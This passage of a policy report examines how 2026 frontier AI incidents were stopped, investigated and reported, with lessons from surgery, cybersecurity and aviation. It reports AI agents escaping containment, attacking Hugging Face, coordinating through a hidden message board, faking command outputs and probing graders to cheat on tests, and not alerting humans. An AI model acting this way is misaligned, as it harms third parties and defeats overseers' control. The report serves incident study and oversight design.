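The proposals differ mainly in who would decide to stop a model and how much they would have to prove. OpenAI would leave the decision with developers. In June 2026, before breaches by its agents became public, OpenAI proposed in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the federal testing centre then called CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release. The centre could recommend changes but not block a model. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

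The main bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Its requirements include independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Officials would learn more about a dangerous model from these measures, but the measures would not stop it. Kelley reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment provisions because of the Hugging Face breach (*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

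Another bipartisan bill, which also cites the breach, goes much further. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems deemed capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Because the test is based on capability, a model that has never misbehaved could meet it, and a capable enough model might meet it permanently.

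Anthropic's draft bill is at the other extreme. The company circulated it privately in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could stop a company from releasing or running a model only when there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

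The Commerce Department could not issue the order itself. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the department would have to petition a federal court with a detailed case, separate from anything an outside evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

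Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that Anthropic's leaked draft bill does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. He also thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model, since it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic agreed to change the draft. The company's head of federal affairs called the wording on state law "not precise enough".

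The Hugging Face breach suggests how high this bar is. The agents escaped their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack, so they would have met the condition about the source of the risk. But the damage was far below $1 billion, so the government would have had to persuade a judge that much greater damage was imminent, using evidence held mostly by OpenAI. Hashim does say the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including how it handles containment failures.

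None of these proposals was close to becoming law in the autumn. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Executive speed and judicial review

Speed is the main argument for letting officials act alone. The attack on Hugging Face was over in less than a week. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator would have up to 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, which would then have to prepare its case. A judge can issue an emergency order within a day, but the attack could easily have been over by then. Officials may also hold classified intelligence about a threat that they cannot readily explain in court.

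The argument for courts is that officials can misuse the power or make mistakes. The June directive took two leading models offline worldwide for 18 days, and critics thought it made the country less safe. Anthropic has an obvious interest here, because officials have already shut it down and could do so again. Hashim attributes the draft to that experience and quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic fears having rules enforced against it more than it worries about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. That interest does not make the concern wrong, since an official who can switch off a company's main product without explanation can also use that power to settle a political dispute.

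The US Constitution may require some court involvement. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. There is a precedent for such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court ruled that a state could require films to be submitted to a censor before release only if any ban was brief, the censor carried the burden of proof, and a court reviewed the decision promptly.

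A similar rule for AI would let officials order a model restricted immediately. The order would lapse after a few days unless a judge extended it, so a mistaken order would interrupt customers' service for a few days rather than 18. The court could weigh the harm on both sides once the immediate danger had passed. For an incident already in progress, this seems better than either the kill-switch bill or Anthropic's draft. There is usually time to go to court first when the dispute is over whether to release a new model.

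Officials would also need milder options than a shutdown, as Rasser's article argues, and developers already have some. An order to remove a model's network tools, or to restrict it to vetted customers, might contain the danger while most people kept using the model. A judge would probably find such an order easier to approve than a shutdown.

### Before a model resumes

A developer that stops a model has to decide when it is safe to restart it. Under the federal key practices, the developer first has to repair the original fault and check that the new barriers work.

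In their practices on technical controls, NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. Developers should use AI systems for this only where an agent that exceeds its instructions could not harm critical systems. Otherwise, testing the repaired controls could cause another incident.

OpenAI's restart on 7 July 2026 shows why checking matters. The company had repaired the package server, but agents were back on the internet early the next day. Testers who spent a few hours looking for a way out might have found one before the agents did. OpenAI would also have needed to examine the agents themselves.

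According to Johnson, the agencies want companies to write "shut down policies" that govern when a model or test should go offline. It would make sense for the same policy to set the conditions for a restart, because staff who write them before an incident aren't yet under pressure from customers who want the model back or from a delayed project. The policy could also name who must be satisfied that the conditions are met, since the executives making the final decision will depend on what their engineers tell them.

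The developer can restore access to a model already in use in stages, starting with vetted customers and keeping tools off or usage limits low until it has seen how the model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues also include a stricter option, keeping the model offline until an independent reviewer approves its return. Under the federal practices, the developer still decides whether its containment is good enough.

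## How incidents are investigated and the lessons passed on

After stopping a misbehaving model, a developer has to find out why it misbehaved, fix the cause and warn others who may have the same problem. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let outsiders help find out why the model misbehaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

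### Preserving the evidence

The most useful evidence about an AI agent is usually its transcript, which records its instructions, written reasoning, the commands it ran and their output. Investigators also need server logs and, ideally, the model, so that they can rerun it in the same situation.

Some of this was missing in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' workspaces had wiped it. None showed the time of each action, and about 7% contained command results that agents had faked while testing ways to fool the software grading them. Wijk and colleagues worked out approximate times, traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on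 the board.

They could not question the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use it either. So they could not run the most direct experiment, which would have been to change one condition at a time (such as whether the task was solvable) and see whether the model still tried to break out.

A retention rule could prevent some of these gaps. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* describes one proposal, SAFE, which more than 120 organisations back. It lists nine categories of evidence to keep after a reportable event, including prompts, tool calls, agents' identities and permissions, and any human approvals. It would make sense for frontier developers to also keep a secure copy of the exact model version involved.

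### The METR and Redwood investigation

METR and Redwood agreed the terms of the investigation with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the data came from 7 July or later. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but OpenAI provided free use of its models for the analysis. The investigators estimate they used about $400,000 worth.

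They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spoke to nine researchers in some depth, and received about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for what they wanted.

The original plan allowed only two days for the investigation. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit, it had added a set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. The investigators revised their report heavily after each return visit. If they had stopped after two days, they would have relied on the first set and might have missed much of what led up to the intrusion.

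Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. No agent alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered reporting what was happening.

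The investigation also found that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grading software worked so that they could fool it. People had assumed they were trying to get the test answers. The finding came from an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It suggests that hiding the answers better would have done little to stop agents that were trying to understand the grader.

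The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. This model had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. They checked its work where they could and found errors. They also found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that its analysis was deliberately misleading. Using another company's model would have reduced that risk, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor.

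### Root causes

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself contributed to the incident.

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the way the task requires. An agent with an impossible task has a reason to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough computing power to run for days.

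These are the immediate causes. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response and planned repairs. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, which could explain why they took assignments from each other, but the investigators could not pursue this.

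The cause of a model's behaviour determines which fix will work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough, but a model deliberately escaping oversight would get around the filter.

The summer's incidents differed in how much fixing the setup would help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Correcting the connection removes much of that danger, though it would not help with a model that realises the systems are real and carries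 on. OpenAI's agents often knew they were going beyond what they were allowed to do. Removing the impossible tasks would take away one reason to cheat, but it would not make them less willing to break rules.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to go further by trying to trace misbehaviour to the training runs that reinforced it and judging whether the developer's planned countermeasures address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts first. The August investigation was a reasonable first stage, but METR can carry out a second only if OpenAI gives it access.

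### Redactions and independence

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. In return, the investigators could state whether the removals affected their conclusions, and they said that nothing important was missing except where they noted it. They noted that OpenAI had removed information about how it trained and used its internal model, which other researchers would need to look for a root cause.

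This arrangement can leave readers with very little to check. METR could publish its main conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not about an incident, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other AI developers move faster.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* praised the investigators but accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has after a crash.

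The criticism of the scope is fair, and METR needs developers' goodwill to be invited back, even though it takes no money from them. But the investigators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, and the company supplied more data when they found gaps. A legal right of access would preserve those benefits without depending on developers' goodwill.

### Checking the after-action report and the repairs

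Fortune noted that OpenAI's report covered a longer period than METR and Redwood's. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. However, Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work. The account of what OpenAI's staff missed and how the company would fix its systems therefore came from OpenAI and advisers it had chosen.

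OpenAI grouped its repairs under four headings: security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. It said it was still reviewing how it handles alignment incidents during training and testing. Somebody outside the company would need to test the finished controls, because OpenAI's staff had thought the package server was safe to use again on 7 July.

Preparing for an outside review can uncover incidents that a developer's own search missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts that METR had requested, Anthropic staff noticed a set that the search had not covered and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and this turned up no further cases as serious as the first four.

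### The EU's requests for information

The EU AI Office can compel answers to some of the questions that METR and Redwood could not ask. OpenAI and Anthropic had both given it documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), which broke the news on 14 October, called this an investigation, but the European Commission had still not opened a formal one by 6 December. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until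 January.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests concern security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The Commission asked whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of, so the replies could help officials check the repairs. It also asked whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

A formal request carries more weight than an invitation to send documents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a provider can be fined for not answering, or for giving incomplete or misleading information.

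The AI Act's exemption for research makes the office's legal position less secure. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research.

METR and Redwood also published their findings within a month of reaching their agreement, while the European Commission has yet to publish any. Its scientific panel of outside experts held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. The experts sign a declaration of confidentiality, which should make companies more willing to share details with them but limits what the experts can pass on to other developers.

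### GovAI's seven recommendations

In a September brief for GovAI, Zaheed Kara proposes making this kind of investigation routine. Each of his seven recommendations addresses a weakness that the 2026 incidents exposed.

| Recommendation | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| 1. Require reports of near misses | California's law did not cover even the Hugging Face breach, let alone the warning signs before it |
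| 2. Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The breach happened during a test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI had never released |
| 3. Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI chose whether to let investigators in and which questions they could ask |
| 4. Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it |
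| 5. Specify what data developers must preserve | Transcripts had gaps, and investigators could not query the main model |
| 6. Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | A frank report can expose the company to legal action |
| 7. Require plans for repairs, check that developers carry them out and share the lessons | Agents were back online a day after OpenAI resumed testing, and EU law does not require developers to share lessons routinely |

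The third recommendation would change the most, because the company under investigation would no longer choose the questions. It would work only with the fifth, since even an investigator with full legal access cannot examine a transcript that nobody kept. Lawmakers would also have to decide who appoints the investigators, because developers given the choice might prefer firms that ask easy questions.

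The seventh recommendation depends on the others. A regulator cannot judge a repair plan if nobody has established the cause, and other developers cannot learn much from a report that leaves out the cause.

### Candour and liability

A good after-action report explains who saw the warning signs and why nobody acted on them. Other developers need this information, but it could also help someone suing the company. A plaintiff claiming negligence generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and OpenAI's admission that staff investigated the June alert and let the test continue would be useful evidence of that. It could also help a prosecutor argue that the company had been reckless.

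On 29 September, about a month after OpenAI published its report, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company in California over the Hugging Face breach. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, the group alleges that OpenAI violated the state's computer-access law. It is seeking a court order, not damages, to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

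Congress may increase the risk. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley plans a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents. At a hearing the day after the lawsuit, Hawley summed up the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". Such a law would give developers a strong reason to prevent breaches, but also a reason to write less about those that occur.

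So far, legal risk has not stopped all disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic both published damaging details without special legal protection. But Hugging Face had announced its breach before OpenAI came forward, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret. No outsider knew about the Medicare breach, and OpenAI took weeks to report it. Legal protection would probably help most with incidents like that one, which only the developer has discovered.

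### Would a safe harbour protect negligence?

A safe harbour is a rule that limits the use of a candid report against the organisation that made it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends one that would protect companies from legal liability arising from participation in a reporting scheme. This could mean only that nobody may use the report as evidence, or it could mean that nobody may sue over an incident the company has reported.

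The main objection to a safe harbour is that it would protect negligent companies. This is convincing against the broader version, under which OpenAI could have ignored its June alert, reported the breach in July and owed Hugging Face nothing. The victim would then bear the losses caused by the developer's carelessness, and developers would have less reason to be careful.

A narrower rule could avoid most of this by protecting the report but not the facts in it. Hugging Face could still sue, demand the alert records and question OpenAI's staff under oath about why the test continued, but it could not quote OpenAI's report as an admission of fault. If the rule protected the facts too, a company's lawyers could keep any damaging fact out of court by putting it in the report.

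The protection should lapse if the company reports late, leaves out important facts it knows or destroys evidence, and it should never cover deliberate or reckless conduct. OpenAI's notice to Australia would be late by any reasonable standard. Regulators would still need to be free to order repairs, and the company would still have to tell the victims.

Under the narrow version, plaintiffs could not quote a report but could still use it to work out where to look for evidence. Companies might therefore want an agency to keep their reports confidential and publish only anonymous lessons. Aviation has a confidential reporting scheme that removes names, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company was involved.

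A safe harbour would not end commercial secrecy either. Several redactions in METR and Redwood's report protected intellectual property, and a company would want to hide its training methods even if nobody could sue it.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining a scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. Companies would then lose money by not reporting. The deposit could be combined with a safe harbour, which only makes reporting less risky.

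With these conditions, a safe harbour is worth piloting, as Kara recommends. The pilot could show whether companies report earlier and in more detail when they are protected. If they do not, lawmakers should end the pilot, because plaintiffs would have lost useful evidence for no benefit.

### Sharing lessons between developers

Leading developers already have a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement behind it, whose parties include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found it unclear how companies had implemented or used the agreement.

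The vulnerability in OpenAI's package server is clearly the kind of weakness members agreed to share. It is less clear where a company would report that its agents leave each other notes and risk failing their own tasks to help the group. Other developers may need that information more. They can install a software update without knowing how the flaw was found, but they will not search for hidden message boards unless they know that agents create them.

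In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum called for "timely notification of actionable information" to the right people. Some of those people work outside its member companies. One outside partner had built all the tests in which Claude entered real systems, so any other customer of that partner would have needed a warning within days, whether or not it belonged to the Forum. Gemini made a similar mistake in a test run by an outside laboratory, so the lesson applied to more than one developer.

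Companies shared most of the year's known lessons by publishing them. OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat conference before releasing its full report, and Anthropic published its findings in stages. Publication reaches small laboratories and test makers as well as the largest developers, but companies leave out details that could help attackers or competitors. Developers therefore need a private channel as well as publication, so that they can share those details with the people who need them.

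Neither works until a company decides to use it. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki and made about 18,000 posts there over two months. It said the industry should already have agreed on standards for reporting such events, and promised its own disclosure framework within weeks. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders had already known about the wiki for weeks, time that other developers could have used to check whether their own agents were doing the same.

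## What checklists, playbooks and reporting schemes have achieved in other fields

A document such as the disclosure framework OpenAI promised after the wiki incident can reduce harm only if someone publishes it, organisations adopt it, their staff use it under pressure, and using it changes the outcome. Publishing it is the easy part, but a company can then sign up and never open the document again, or its staff can follow every step without improving the outcome.

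Wide adoption of a playbook is weak evidence that it works, because staff may not use it properly and it may not prevent harm when they do. If 80% of companies adopt a playbook, their staff use it properly in half of their incidents, and it prevents serious harm in a quarter of those, it would prevent serious harm in only about 10% of all incidents.

Frontier AI developers have used such documents for only a few years, so most of the evidence on the later links comes from other fields. The best evidence comes from surgery, because hospitals perform many similar operations and record deaths.

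### One surgical checklist, three results

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safe surgery, which researchers condensed into a 19-item checklist. The surgical team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Each time, staff confirm basic steps aloud, such as the patient's identity, the place to cut, the antibiotics and the sponge count. Before the first cut, everyone also gives their name and role.

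*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients who had surgery before eight hospitals introduced a safety checklist with patients who had surgery afterwards. The hospitals were in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. Deaths fell by almost half and complications by more than a third. Britain started a national checklist programme within weeks, and the WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year.

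A much larger test followed in Ontario, which from July 2010 required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Hospitals adopted the checklist quickly. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals and found that deaths and complications barely changed.

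The third study, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015), used random assignment. Five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist one after another in random order, a "stepped-wedge" design. Each specialty served as its own comparison, and the staggered start helped the researchers separate the checklist's effect from other changes over time. Complications fell sharply, and the average hospital stay fell by 0.8 days.

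| Study | Design | Operations | Measured use | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, eight hospitals | 7,688 | Staff took all six safety steps studied for 34% of patients before and 57% after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals | 215,711 | At least 98% after June 2010, by the hospitals' own count | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |
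| Haugen and colleagues | Random order of introduction, five specialties | 5,295 | Staff completed all three parts in 73% of operations | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant | 19.9% to 12.4% |

### Why the surgical results differed

Part of the difference comes from the patients. About 60% of the Ontario operations were day surgery and a fifth were eye operations, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. But deaths also did not fall significantly in Ontario's emergency operations, where more than 4% of patients died. The Ontario figures are consistent with a fall in the odds of death of up to about a fifth, but are hard to reconcile with the near-halving in the first study.

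The hospitals also introduced the checklist in very different ways. In the eight-hospital study, each site had a local investigator in charge, support from the hospital's administration and a full-time data collector. The researchers visited every site and told each investigator where the hospital was falling short. Ontario required no formal team training, though almost all its hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. More than a third of the Ontario hospitals started using the checklist in April 2010, shortly before public reporting began, and some may have been more concerned with their reported figures than with changing how they performed surgery.

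Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect compliance with the checklist, but The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, which covers an editorial by the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape, casts doubt on those reports. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell by 77% for patients whose checklist was complete, and did not fall when staff completed only part of it. Some of that gap reflects differences between the patients, because staff are less likely to finish a checklist while trying to save someone who is dying.

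*Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019) later examined what changed in the operating room in three of the Norwegian trial's five specialties. Before the checklist, 54.5% of operations included antibiotics before the first cut. After its introduction, the figure was 68.5% where staff completed the whole checklist and 46.1% where they used none of it. Surgical infections fell by about half overall. The hospital had put members of the project team in operating rooms to coach staff, held review meetings after two weeks and two months, and displayed compliance rates on posters outside. These results have the same weakness as the Dutch ones, since staff did not skip the checklist at random, but they show a plausible route from the checklist to fewer infections.

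The first study's before-and-after design is another reason for caution, because it cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of anything else that improved at the same time. Staff may also have performed better because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). At one of the eight hospitals, staff had already taken all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients and continued at the same rate, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not measure, may have helped, or something other than the checklist may have been responsible.

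Urbach and colleagues also used a before-and-after comparison, so design alone cannot explain the disagreement. But they included nearly every hospital in Ontario, which avoids publication bias. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more. If each had written up its own results, journals would probably have published more of the successes.

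The Norwegian trial has the strongest design but only five groups. Orthopaedic operations also rose from 33% to 55% of the total during the trial, though the effect on complications remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Together, the studies make it likely that the checklist reduces complications where staff are coached and actually use it. The evidence that it saves lives is weaker, and Ontario's reporting rule led to adoption on paper without a clear benefit to patients.

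Emergency surgery is the closest parallel to responding to an AI incident, and checklist use there looks unreliable. In *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, staff did not fill in the checklist for 38% of emergency operations. They made the pause before the first cut in only 67%.

A tool also has to cover the stage where problems start. *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System* describes a non-randomised trial of 9,009 operations in which staff supplemented the WHO's operating-room checklist with others for the periods before and after surgery. Complications and emergency reoperations fell further with the preoperative checklist, while complications rose in the comparison group. Many problems had apparently started before the patient reached the operating room, too early for the WHO checklist to do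 much about them.

### Incident response playbooks

Cybersecurity playbooks are closer in content to what AI developers need, but there is much less evidence that they work. Although 140 of 200 security staff in one survey said they used playbooks, *How Ready is Your Ready?* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2022) found little or no public data on whether playbooks improve the response to an incident. It reported two small studies that began to test this.

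In one study, 12 staff from two organisations each wrote two playbooks after short training sessions. They followed an earlier version of NIST's SP 800-61 for one and a government-backed method that produces a flowchart for the other. Most finished within about 45 minutes and found the methods fairly easy to learn. Three outside experts judged that 11 of the 24 playbooks had too little detail to be usable.

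Many of the weak playbooks left out whom to contact, and some left out steps the writers took for granted, such as checking whether an alert was false. A few relied too much on automation. For example, a rule that automatically locks accounts during a password attack could lock out the administrators who need to stop it. These playbooks covered familiar attacks on networks the writers knew well, so a playbook for an unfamiliar AI failure would probably have more gaps.

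In the second study, one organisation used two of the best playbooks on its live network. An insider then staged three attacks without warning the staff. In the first attack, two experienced technicians noticed the intrusion within 12 minutes and traced it within an hour. A junior colleague missed the alert at least 19 times and took 335 hours to file a full report. In the second attack, an experienced technician finished in 65 minutes, but the junior technician had still not recognised the attack when the researchers ended the exercise after 11 days.

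The experienced technicians thought the playbooks guided them correctly but gave most of the credit to their own knowledge. One said that "looking at the playbook just slowed me down". The junior technician did not know what an alert looked like on the new dashboard, and so did not know when to open the playbook. After the technician noticed the first attack, a supervisor rejected three initial reports because they lacked detail.

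The organisation then revised the playbooks and the procedures around them, and the junior staff did better in the third exercise. One of them had joined only days earlier, so practice alone does not explain the improvement. But only five people took part in the exercises, and nobody faced the same attack without a playbook for comparison, so the study is better evidence of how playbooks fail than of how much time they save.

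It is therefore still largely unknown whether rehearsed plans shorten real breaches. A survey comparing companies that rehearse with companies that do not could mislead, because those that rehearse probably also have larger security teams and better monitoring. Researchers would need to run something like the Norwegian trial, training some teams earlier than others and measuring how quickly each responds.

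### A government channel that companies stopped using

Congress required CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing programme in a 2015 law. Companies and government agencies use it to exchange technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server. The programme is meant to spread warnings between organisations, whereas playbooks cover what happens inside one. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has reviewed it repeatedly.

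DHS OIG (2020) found that CISA had increased the number of participants and the volume of indicators. It still recommended getting participants to share more of their own information, because a network has little to pass on if most members only receive it. DHS OIG (2022) found that the programme still needed upgrades and more staff.

The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* says that the number of participants in CISA's threat-sharing service fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators they shared fell by 93%. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that CISA partly blamed a single federal partner that had stopped contributing. The earlier volume had therefore depended heavily on one member. The inspector general also criticised CISA for having no outreach strategy.

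The programme may not have given members enough in return. Mondaq's *IG report finds cyber info sharing works but barriers remain* describes a single all-inclusive feed, which each recipient has to search for what matters to it. Agencies were also reluctant to pass on what companies had told the government, partly to protect ongoing operations, and classification made some sharing impractical. The 2015 law shields companies from lawsuits over the indicators they share, but that protection was not enough to keep them involved.

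CISA could meet its legal duties even with so few participants. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (DHS OIG, 2025) found that the agency had met the law's requirements but had no final plan for the programme after the law expired. Governments that set up a channel for AI incidents should therefore measure whether warnings lead recipients to fix something, as well as whether the channel exists and how many members it has.

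### Limited immunity in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary safety reporting programme in April 1975. Pilots had a reason to stay silent, since the FAA can fine them or suspend their certificates. Within four months, the FAA had arranged for NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive and analyse the reports.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how NASA handles reports of hazards and mistakes, which anyone can submit, including pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA sends it to the relevant authorities with the names still attached. Otherwise, NASA time-stamps the strip that identifies the reporter, sends it back as a receipt and keeps no copy. It then deletes any other details that could identify the people involved. As soon as it has done so, it can send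 urgent safety information to the FAA.

The FAA offers reporters two protections. It does not use the reports as evidence in enforcement, apart from information about crimes and accidents. And if it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person filed a report and meets certain conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
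- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

These rules resemble the narrower safe harbour for AI developers, which would protect the report but not the facts in it. The rules also exclude the worst cases, so under similar ones the Hugging Face breach would probably count as an accident and get no protection. An early report about the agents' message board might qualify.

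Most AI notification deadlines begin only when the developer discovers an incident, so a company could gain time by ignoring its own alerts. The FAA's wording, "should have been aware", would prevent this. Regulators would have to decide when a competent developer would have noticed the incident, which would lead to arguments, but courts settle similar questions in negligence cases.

The scheme has lasted more than 50 years, and the FAA reports no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. Aviation groups defended the immunity at congressional hearings in 1979 and 1980, which suggests that the people it protects value it. It is hard to tell how many crashes the reports have prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period and no comparable group of pilots went without the scheme.

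### The conditions for success

The tools did best where someone had the time and authority to make them work. The eight hospitals had local leaders, and the Norwegian hospitals had coaches in the operating room. The security team in Stevens and colleagues' study made progress after managers decided to change the playbook because of two bad exercises. An AI developer that gives the job to an engineer who already has a full workload should expect results closer to Ontario's.

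Someone also has to check whether staff use the tool, without relying on what they report. The Norwegian researchers recorded which parts of the checklist staff completed and found that it was incomplete in more than a quarter of operations. For an AI incident playbook, an auditor could compare the logs with the written steps and see how long staff took to pause a test after an alert.

A playbook's instructions have to suit the least experienced person who may be on duty. Experts can fill gaps from memory, so a drill with a company's best responders may make a poor playbook look good. Surprise drills with junior staff, at night or at a weekend, would be more informative. They would also test whether the phone numbers work, a check that would have been useful before the Medicare breach.

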